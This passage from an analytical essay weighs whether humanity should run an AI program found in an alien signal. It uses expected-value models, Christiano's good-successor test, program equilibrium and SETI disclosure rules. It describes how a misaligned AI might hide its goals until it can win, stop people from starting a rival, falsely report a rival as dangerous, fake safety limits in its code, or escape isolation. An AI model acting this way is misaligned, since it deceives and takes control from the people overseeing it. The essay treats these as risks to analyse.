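Excluding such senders makes the trade much more attractive. When receivers ran every program, the trade paid if *cq* > *p*, with *q* here standing for the chance that a human AI would be faithful if we were the senders. Let *g* be the share of incoming programs that come from civilisations with the same policy as ours. A receiver that runs only those gives up *gp* on average instead of *p*, so the policy pays if

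*cq* > *gp*.

With *q* = 0.6, *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.3, running everything loses, because *qc* is 0.18, which is less than *p*. If *g* is also 0.3, the conditional policy wins, because *qc* is still 0.18 but *pg* is only 0.06. Whenever *c* and *g* are equal, they cancel and the condition becomes *q* > *p*, however few civilisations take part.

This assumes that receivers can recognise one another's programs perfectly. If they wrongly accepted half of the outsiders, each would give up 0.65 × 0.2, or 0.13, and the policy would still be worthwhile. But if they also rejected half of the members, their test would be no better than tossing a coin, and the loss of 0.10 would exceed the gain, which would fall to 0.09.

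### Promises about sending

Civilisations might instead try to reduce the number of dangerous messages. The commenter who suspected that friendly messages are common proposed that humans commit now to never sending a program that attacks its receivers, in the hope that others have done the same. They weren't sure this would be a good deal, because we would also give up whatever we might gain from such attacks.

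The promise would be hard to keep. The people making it are worried about what might arrive from space, but the people who must keep it will have a powerful AI and little to fear from messages. They could break it without anyone on Earth today finding out. The best safeguard would be to build the rule into the AI's goals from the start, so that a faithful AI would go on obeying it after its makers lost interest. Announcing the promise in a message would not show that it was sincere, since a liar could make the same announcement.

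Even if every civilisation kept the promise, it would restrain only AIs that obey their makers. All 30 hostile senders in the example escaped their makers' control, so *q* would stay at 0.25. The promise would help more if people mainly want to survive. Suppose it raised the share of faithful AIs that spare their receivers from one in four to three in four. With 2 hostile senders, the chance that people survive running a program would rise from 21 to 62.5 per cent. With 30, it would rise only from 6 to 19 per cent, still below a 20 per cent chance of surviving alone.

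*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humanity transmit a warning advising other civilisations to stay cautious. A misaligned AI built later on Earth could not overtake the signal, because nothing travels faster than light. The drawback is that listeners who believed the warning might also refuse a program from a faithful human AI. Such a warning is easier to believe than a promise, because a civilisation planning to send a trap would be foolish to first teach its victims to distrust it.

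*Warning aliens* suggests that silence could become a stabilising norm and give dangerous AIs less reason to act aggressively. But a general norm of silence would also discourage honest senders, and a desperate civilisation needs to hear from them.

### Christiano's test for generosity

Christiano gave his fullest account of how to be generous only to those who would do the same in a 2018 essay about which unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9. He was very unsure how many AIs would qualify. When pressed for a number, he guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own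 terms could recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment, though more thought might lower this to nothing or raise it above 90 per cent.

His example of a good successor was the simulated civilisation that he also used to argue with causal decision theorists. Humans would keep restarting a simulation of the Earth until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and then hand control to that civilisation.

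The newcomers would live inside computers, perhaps at a thousand times our speed, so they could soon overtake us. An ecological disaster would not threaten them directly. Aligning AI would also be easier for them than for us, because they wouldn't think much more slowly than the AI they were building.

If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet, but civilisations like it would keep appearing in other civilisations' simulations and receiving planets there. Christiano called this an interstellar shuffle and thought it much better for everyone than a 10 per cent risk of extinction. He was sceptical of the objection that people would rather stay in their own world than live on in an alien simulation.

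The shuffle goes wrong if some civilisations accept planets but never give them up. Suppose there are 100 civilisations, half generous and half selfish, and each has a 10 per cent chance of extinction if it keeps its planet. Suppose also that a simulated civilisation always survives once it takes over, and that generous and selfish civilisations evolve equally often.

| What the generous civilisations do | Planets the generous end up with | Planets the selfish end up with | Planets left empty |
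|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their planets | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Hand over to whoever evolves | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Hand over only to the generous | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Unconditional generosity saves five planets from extinction, but the selfish get all of that benefit plus another 20 planets. Christiano noted that such a transfer would be acceptable under some moral views but not under many others.

His remedy was the test of kindness, in which the simulators would release only people who would themselves give control to simulated aliens rather than risk extinction. In the discussion that followed, he restated this as a rule that the simulators should release people with a probability equal to the chance that those people would follow the same rule. If the tests suggested that this chance was 70 per cent, the simulators would release them with a probability of 70 per cent.

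The test would take a lot of resources. If only one civilisation in ten would accept the trade, the simulators would need about ten attempts to find one. They would also have to give the simulated people a convincing sky and record of past life so that they believed they had evolved naturally, since people who suspected a test might behave better than usual. Christiano thought the simulators could use far fewer resources by studying individuals and small groups as they faced the most relevant decisions. He imagined predicting what the modern world would do without ever simulating a population of more than 100,000.

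He admitted that this was a hopelessly impractical way to make an AI and that the whole idea was "completely insane". He used it to argue that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. The thought experiment also shows how much information his kind of conditional generosity requires, because the simulators can watch the other side's whole history, change the circumstances and run the decision again.

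### Passing control along a chain

One commenter on the essay pointed out that judging a civilisation by its own chances of aligning its AI isn't enough, because if it fails, it may hand control to another civilisation, which may hand control to a third. The commenter pictured civilisations as points in a network, with arrows showing how likely each is to pass control to each of the others. Some arrows lead to final outcomes, such as extinction or an aligned AI. This is a Markov chain, similar to the one behind Google's original method for ranking web pages. The aim is to choose our own arrows so that control is likely to reach a good outcome.

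Suppose that each civilisation has a 0.3 chance of aligning its AI, that every civilisation about to fail hands over control in time, and that a handover works with a chance of 0.9. With no handovers, the chance of success is 0.3. One handover adds 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.189, which brings the total to 0.49. A second raises it to 0.61. If the chain can continue without limit, the total is

0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.81.

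A group of mediocre civilisations could therefore do very well by relying on one another. But a civilisation may not realise that it is failing until its AI has taken control. If only half of failing civilisations hand over in time, the limit drops to 0.44. The figure of 0.81 also counts every success equally. If each alien success is worth half as much to us as our own, the unlimited chain is worth 0.56, compared with 0.3 if we never hand over.

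The commenter warned against giving control to a CooperateBot, a civilisation that would pass control to anybody. If it always passed control on, choosing it would be the same as choosing a civilisation at random. If it first tried to align its own AI, the damage would be smaller but still serious. Suppose that a random civilisation having control is worth 0.2 to us, because many are selfish or cruel. A CooperateBot that tries alignment first is then worth 0.3 + 0.63 × 0.2, or 0.43, whereas a civilisation that checks its successors as carefully as we do is worth 0.81. We would want to help civilisations that help only those who check in the same way, and so on down the chain.

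The commenter also suggested a club of civilisations that outsiders could recognise without simulating them in detail. Each member would have some chance of solving alignment and, if it failed, would mostly pass control to other members. The commenter doubted that this was the best possible strategy. It avoids an endless series of checks, but only if selfish civilisations can't imitate the features that identify members.

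An alien message might end the chain in a single step. If the senders solved alignment, their AI is already one of the final outcomes and will not need to hand over to anyone. But the program may have passed through several civilisations before it reached us. We would then also want to know how the earlier receivers chose what to pass on, but the message might not mention them.

### Smaller worlds and harder predictions

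Christiano's test is difficult in practice mainly because the simulated people must face the same choice as their simulators, so they need a simulation of their own. A complete simulation of them must include everything their computers do, so each civilisation would have less computing power than the one above it. If a civilisation could spare at most a tenth of its computing for the next, the third one down would have at most a thousandth of ours. The commenter who described this chain of simulations objected that perfect simulation could pass control only to smaller and smaller civilisations.

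Christiano replied that the simulators could leave out the inner simulation and fake its results. To learn what a person would do after seeing the output of an enormous computation, they could show the person a made-up output, which takes little more computing than simulating the person. They could try many outputs, watch how various groups responded, and perhaps recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society makes decisions.

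The commenter was not convinced, because long before a civilisation hands control to an AI, its people will be using computers to think, and the simulations they run will affect their opinions and politics at every stage. Simulators who left out those computations would have to guess how the society would have developed with them, which takes a better understanding of alien societies than humans have. The commenter thought gaining that understanding might be about as hard as alignment, because anyone who could predict simulated aliens that well could perhaps use the same knowledge to align AIs made from them.

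Another commenter worried that the simulated people might build an AI of their own before the test was over. If the simulators stopped them early to prevent this, the simulated people might not have had time to make any decision worth observing.

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on the essay written partly with GPT-4, is more hopeful, because such tests would give everyone who might be simulated a reason to cooperate. But the same incentive encourages deception, and the commentary acknowledges that a simulated civilisation might pretend to be nice to exploit its simulators' good nature. It adds that the simulated people would probably be capable of pain, and that our usual empathy would not protect them by default. If nine civilisations in ten failed the test, the simulators would also have to decide what to do with the people in them.

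The commentary objects that "nice" is too vague for an argument that relies on it so heavily. Christiano did define it narrowly, as a willingness to give simulated aliens control rather than risk extinction. But a civilisation could pass this test and still be horrible to live in, or fail it because its people loved their home too much to gamble with it. The commentary suggests favouring civilisations that, until they are wiser, leave deep space alone and build no AI they don't understand. By that standard, broadcasting a powerful AI to strangers would count against the sender.

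### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied a much simpler version of the problem in which cooperating only with cooperators is possible. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, where each player writes a program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program compares its own code with the other player's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit it get $3 each. If one of them switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to change. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate in a single round, without trusting each other or being able to retaliate later.

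Comparing code is a clumsy test, because one extra space can make a program defect against an otherwise identical copy. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Christiano and four colleagues described programs that rely instead on the kind of proof Critch uses in his account of acausal trade. One of them, FairBot, cooperates with any opponent that it can prove will cooperate with it, however the opponent's code is written. FairBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, though it could earn $5 by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same work, defects against CooperateBot and earns the $5, but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

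A program can also simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, the simulations can nest endlessly, as in acausal trade. Caspar Oesterheld, who also developed the idea of multiverse-wide cooperation, explains his solution on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, one of the simulations will eventually cooperate immediately, after about 20 steps on average, and each level above will copy it. The drawback is that the program cooperates with a defector 5 per cent of the time.

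Christiano's rule could in principle avoid an endless series of simulations in the same way. If simulators released people without testing them one time in 20, every chain of tests would eventually stop. But 20 nested civilisations would be far beyond anybody's resources if each had a tenth of the computing power of the one above, whereas 20 nested programs of a few lines each are easy to run.

Programs that copy their opponent will also cooperate with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and the AXRP interview discusses how to prevent this. Exploiting CooperateBot isn't always wise, however. An entrant in an online contest of this kind advised leaving unconditional cooperators alone if the contest was likely to contain more programs that enforced fair treatment. If alien civilisations reasoned the same way, a generous receiver might be safer despite its carelessness. A misaligned AI that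 met no such enforcers would have no reason to avoid exploiting the receiver.

### A message is not the player

In program equilibrium, each program reads the other player's code, which completely determines what that player will do. The receiver of an alien message can also read code, but it is the code of the AI in the message. To cooperate conditionally, the receiver needs to know whether the senders would have run a program from Earth. The senders may never have faced that decision, and their AI's code need not show how they would have made it.

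The senders also chose what to put in the message, and it may not be the AI they use themselves. A misaligned AI could write a new program to send, with generous rules in the parts that are easy to read and the program's real purpose somewhere else. Readers might learn little even from code that hides nothing, because a small program that learns will get most of its abilities after it starts running. FairBot can find proofs about its opponents because they were written to be short and simple. Proving that the senders of a complex message were generous would be even harder than proving the message safe.

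The senders might include a history of their own good deeds, perhaps including planets they had given up. Even a true history might not help. A participant in an online discussion of the prisoner's dilemma explained that selfish people often cooperate when they expect to meet again, so their past kindness doesn't show what they would do when nobody could repay or punish them. The senders may have been kind to neighbours who could retaliate, but Earth can't retaliate.

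The senders know even less about us, and if they were generous, it can't have been because they saw that we would be. In a debate about whether successful civilisations could save failed ones, one participant mocked humans for shouting offers of payment to aliens they couldn't see while admitting they didn't know how to make the payment depend on what the aliens did. Receivers who promise to cooperate only with cooperators are in much the same position. Unless they can tell which senders would cooperate, the promise has no effect on what they do.

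But the AI itself could study us once it was running on Earth. Considerate senders could build an AI that worked out whether its receivers would have shared space with a weaker civilisation, and left more of the region to those who would. A generous receiver would then do better than a selfish one, even though the senders had never heard of either. By that time, however, the AI would already have control, and it would reward generosity only if its makers had wanted it to. The receiver would have to judge the makers' intentions before starting the program.

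Receivers could make the judgement easier by demanding a short program with openly stated goals and a limit in the code that left them a third of their region. Senders who took the receivers' side seriously might send such a program, because they would know how little a receiver can check. A misaligned AI could satisfy a reliable check only by accepting the same limit, so it would gain less from every planet. Suppose that 6 of the 10 honest senders and 3 of the 30 hostile ones met this standard. Among the programs that passed, *q* would be 6/9, or 0.67, well above the 0.4 that the receiver needed.

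This policy would turn away four honest senders who hadn't included a limit, and a desperate receiver might never hear from anyone else. *q* also improves only if humans can tell a real limit from one that a superintelligence designed to look real. If the hostile senders could fake the limit, all 30 would pass along with the 6 honest ones, and *q* would fall to 0.17, lower than if the receiver had demanded nothing.

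## Waiting, secrecy and who gets to decide

Every calculation so far has compared running the program with never running it. A receiver can also store the code and decide later, when a more capable humanity could study it with better tools.

### What a delay can buy

Waiting helps only if the receiver learns something that could change its decision. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be on track, with a 90 per cent chance of a good future, or in trouble, with a 10 per cent chance of one. Nobody can yet tell which, so *p* is 0.5. If *q* and *v* are also 0.5 and *h* is 0, running the program now is worth 0.25 and never running it is worth 0.5.

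Suppose humanity can wait until it knows which case it is in. If it is on track, it leaves the program alone and expects 0.9. If it is in trouble, it runs the program and expects 0.25 instead of 0.1. The average is 0.575, which is better than either other policy.

| Policy | Expected worth |
|---|---|
| Run the program now | 0.25 |
| Never run it | 0.5 |
| Wait, and run it only if in trouble | 0.575 |
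| The same, but humans recognise trouble in time only half the time | 0.538 |
| The same, and they also run it by mistake in one on-track case in ten | 0.505 |

Studying the alien AI's code adds little in this example. Even if researchers could prove that the AI was faithful, its future would be worth 0.5, the same as humanity can expect without it. The proof helps only when humans also know that they are in trouble, and then it raises the total from 0.575 to 0.6. A receiver in this position should put more effort into understanding its own AI than the alien one.

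The last two rows of the table show the main weakness of waiting. People can run the alien AI as a last resort only while they still control their computers, and an AI that had made their situation hopeless would have a strong reason to stop them from starting a rival. If it hid its goals until it was strong enough to win, people would discover the danger and lose the power to act at about the same time. They may need to start the alien program well before then, because a small program that has to learn about Earth could take weeks or months to match an AI that was already running.

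So people would have to act on early signs, when *p* is hardest to judge. With these numbers, they should run the program only if they are at least 81 per cent sure that they are in trouble, because running it loses 0.65 if they are wrong and gains only 0.15 if they are right. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe now range from almost zero to near certainty, so they are unlikely to agree that this threshold has been met in the last months before somebody builds a powerful AI.

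### Waiting for an AI of our own

Turchin thinks the best protection would be to postpone any deliberate search for alien signals until humanity has built its own strong AI, which could check messages much as antivirus software checks files. He expected the delay to last only a few decades. The physicist Alexander Panov told him that postponement wouldn't work, and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin largely conceded the point because the field has many enthusiastic and independent groups. He also admitted that our AI might be defeated by an alien one with millions of years of machine evolution behind it.

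This is good advice for a civilisation that expects to succeed in building an AI it can trust, because it will then no longer need the alien one and can examine it at leisure. But if it fails, it will be too late to run the alien program. Following the advice to the end therefore means giving up the program as a last resort, which is hard to reconcile with Turchin's own exception for a humanity that sees catastrophe approaching.

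There may be a period when human-built AI can analyse the alien code but nobody would trust it to run the world. Its analysis might be very useful, but people who are considering the alien program because they distrust their own AI can't rely heavily on that AI's opinion. A misaligned AI would have a reason to report that a rival is dangerous, whatever it finds.

### Destroying the message

Hippke and Learned argue that nobody can certify a complex message as safe. People can read plain text and simple pictures on paper, but anything more elaborate needs a computer, and even unpacking a compressed file means carrying out the senders' instructions. They don't think isolating the computer solves the problem, because people must communicate with an AI to gain anything from it, and a small chance of escape each year adds up. A 1 per cent annual chance becomes 63 per cent over a century. They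 say the cautious course is to destroy the message.

But if humanity's own prospects are poor, destroying the message is also a gamble, and it can't be undone if it goes badly. In the example above, permanently destroying the program is worth 0.5, while storing it securely is worth up to 0.575.

The important word is "securely". If there is a chance *u* that somebody runs the stored program too early, storage is worth

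0.575(1 − *u*) + 0.25*u*,

which is more than 0.5 only if *u* is below 23 per cent. A receiver who can't keep the chance that low would do better to destroy every copy, if it can. Hippke and Learned point out that it probably can't when the message repeats and amateurs are able to record it.

### The rules for a detection

The closest thing to international rules comes from the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body. It adopted a declaration on detected signals in 1989 and a shorter version in 2010, under which scientists should announce a confirmed detection promptly, openly and widely.

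The Academy's current *Declaration of Principles* (2026), dated 1 June, keeps the commitment to openness. Under it, investigators who have confirmed a signal should publish a report that includes the underlying data and "any detected information content". All data bearing on the discovery should be "preserved and disseminated to the international scientific community", with copies in at least two places. Scientists who followed these rules would publish any program the signal contained.

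The declaration also asks scientists not to reply before international consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. When announcing it, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) described replying as a decision that belongs to all of humanity. But the declaration has no such rule about running code from the message. This is a strange gap, since a program could act within days, while a reply might take thousands of years to have any effect. The closest provisions are a mention of "precautionary protocols" for protecting evidence and a promise to work with lawyers on managing the release of information.

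The declaration also isn't binding. Its drafters decided against asking institutions to sign it and treated it as a statement of best practice. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), they invited comments on the August 2025 draft from more than 350 people, mostly researchers in the field, and 30 replied. That may be a reasonable way to write guidance for astronomers, but it doesn't give anyone a mandate to decide what happens to the Earth. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) notes that there is no universally supported approach even to replying.

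### Secrecy or openness

Barnett criticised the 2010 rules in his 2022 survey. He expected a message discovered today to be on the internet within days, and he wanted somebody to review candidate signals before they became public. He didn't think a ban on listening would win much support, but he hoped a careful academic paper on dangerous information might persuade the field to change its policy. The 2026 revision of the rules did not add a review of signals before they become public.

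Turchin would go much further. He wants the discoverers and a small group of trustees to keep the signal's exact origin secret, and he would not let anyone publish the full message or store it on a computer connected to the internet. The origin matters as much as the content because a private dish one to three metres across might be enough to record a strong signal. If a dangerous message became known, he would ban people from downloading it or owning the equipment to do so, and use a satellite to jam the signal.

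Secrecy creates its own danger. Turchin describes a race that begins when the world learns that one country has received a message from the Andromeda galaxy and is trying to decipher it. Other countries rush to build telescopes and point them the same way. They can't know whether the first country will run the program, even if it swears it won't, and each may decide to run it before a rival does. The race would be worse if the message promised power to whoever started the program first.

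Supporters of openness think this kind of suspicion is the greater risk. *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) reviews the dispute. Wisian and Traphagan argued in 2020 that a state might try to monopolise contact with aliens, and recommended tighter security at observatories. Wright, Haramia and Swiney answered that a monopoly was unlikely for technical and political reasons, and that sharing data would protect the world better than keeping it secret. Garrett, who led the work on the 2026 declaration, agrees that openness should be the default. Independent scientists with access to the data can catch instrument faults, interference and dishonest interpretations.

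Garrett accepts that a message with useful content is harder to handle than a simple beacon. Governments can compete without controlling the channel, since they can all receive the same message and race to apply it. Large companies can do the same. They have the computing power, the AI and sometimes the antennas to work alone, and they have no duty to disclose what they find. They could also be misled by an AI system trained on human language, which might produce a fluent translation that reflects its training more than the signal. Nobody can take back a message after releasing it. Garrett still prefers careful stewardship to leaving a message unread, but he raises questions for future guidance and doesn't propose specific rules.

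His strongest argument against secrecy is that astronomers may have to share a signal's location before anyone realises it contains a message. Other observatories need to know where to look to confirm the signal, and a faint data stream might be detected only after better telescopes had examined what seemed to be a plain beacon. By then, many people would have the recording or the means to make one. News of a signal can also leak before it is confirmed. The press heard about a candidate called blc1 while astronomers were still analysing it, and it turned out to be human radio interference.

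In a rehearsal called *A Sign in Space*, the organisers transmitted a simulated alien message and released the data to the public. Thousands of people worked on it and extracted the message within days, but they needed another year to decode the picture inside, a diagram of amino acids. If a real message contained a program, thousands of people might have the code long before anyone knew what it was for.

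Sharing a message openly helps people find out whether it is genuine, but also makes it much harder to stop somebody from running an AI found in it. A compromise would be to share everything until there were signs of executable code, and then restrict the code. That might work for a faint signal that only a few large telescopes could record, but the restriction would come too late for a bright signal that many others could record.

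### Twenty groups with one program

Suppose 20 groups hold the code and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of running it. The chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. A thousand groups with a 0.1 per cent chance each would produce almost the same result.

The groups needn't be reckless or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take an action that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, the action will happen more often than is good for the group. Suppose running the program would be a mistake and each of the 20 groups studies it honestly. Some will overestimate *q* and others will underestimate it, but whether the program runs depends entirely on the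 most optimistic group.

The 64 per cent figure applies only if the groups' errors are unrelated. If they all relied on the same translation, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the total risk would be closer to 5 per cent. But then nobody would be likely to notice if the translation was wrong.

Bostrom and his colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is friendlier to independent action and observes that people often mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The warning is fair, because a cautious majority can be wrong and a lone dissenter can show this by succeeding. But this defence of independent action is weaker here, because a dissenter who wrongly runs the program leaves nobody able to learn from the mistake.

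Too many vetoes can also block the right decision. Suppose humanity is in trouble, running the program is right, and each of 20 governments has a 90 per cent chance of recognising this. If they must all agree, the chance that they run it is only 12 per cent. A majority vote would almost always give the right answer if the governments judged independently. They might not, since they would all have read the same message, which the sender may have written to persuade them. Hippke and Learned worry that an AI promising cures or salvation could win over most of the public, in which case a vote would offer little protection.

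Any policy of running the program only in an emergency requires control over the copies. In the earlier example, storage was better than destruction only if the chance of an early start was below 23 per cent. With 20 independent holders, each must have less than a 1.3 per cent chance of starting the program during the whole wait. With one well-guarded copy, the holder could be more than ten times as likely to start it early, and storage would still be better than destruction. But that holder would be deciding for eight billion people, and might be tempted to declare an emergency.

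The companies that Garrett expects to join the race to decode a message include the sort that build powerful AI. If competition between them makes humanity's prospects poor, the people best able to run the alien program would also be the ones whose haste created the need for it, so they would be bad judges of whether the emergency was real.

No existing body is ready to take the decision from them. Boyle (2026), in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*, quotes Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, on how to respond to a signal. Vakoch expects a confirmed detection to finally get the United Nations' attention and allow a globally representative assembly to meet. If that assembly first met after the announcement, the code might already be public, so governments that wanted a real choice about running it would have to agree on custody before any message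 arrived.

### Warning others about Earth

A misaligned AI built on Earth could send other civilisations a message containing an AI, leaving them to decide whether to run it. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that we warn them while we still control our transmitters. The warning would be that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI, and that listeners should never "execute, compile, or build anything" based on a signal from Earth until they have somehow verified that no such AI is in charge. We could send it with existing equipment, such as the transmitters that space agencies use to talk to distant probes.

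Much of the expected benefit is on Earth. An AI deciding whether to seize power would have to weigh the risk of failing against what it could gain. If other civilisations had learned to distrust signals from Earth, it would have less to gain, so it might be slightly less inclined to try. The message could also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well. An AI that thought it might one day meet them would then have a selfish reason to spare us. Sending the message to distant targets, such as stars in Andromeda, would prolong the AI's uncertainty, because it would have to wait about five million years before it could conclude that no reply was coming.

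Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections. One thought the distances and energy required made success incredibly unlikely, and called the plan a whimsical science-fiction idea that would take money from saving lives in sub-Saharan Africa. Another asked why aliens wouldn't already know what was happening here, since most of them presumably passed through this stage thousands or millions of years ago. A defender of the proposal answered that the main aim was to improve our bargaining position with our own AI. He compared it to shouting out of a window that Jack is in the room and about to kill you. You don't know whether the police are outside, but you hope Jack will hesitate. The critic replied that if the aliens might be watching anyway, the AI would already have to allow for them, so the broadcast would add nothing.

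The warning would also reach far fewer civilisations than the AI's own broadcast could. A transmitter a million times as powerful can reach a billion times the volume of space, so an AI that used a large part of the solar system to broadcast would mostly reach civilisations that had never heard from us. The plan is better suited to making an AI hesitate than to protecting aliens, and an AI that understood this difference in reach might hesitate only briefly.

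Hippke and Learned advise human senders to transmit pictures, music or a plain encyclopaedia, and never any code. People can easily follow that advice today, though a misaligned AI would ignore it.

The proposed warning is also stricter than the paper's advice to humans, which would allow them to gamble on an alien signal if they expected to build a paperclip maximiser themselves. Some of the aliens who heard us might be in that position. An honest message would tell them how likely we thought our AI was to be faithful, because a desperate civilisation that received a program from Earth would use our *p* as the starting point for its *q*.
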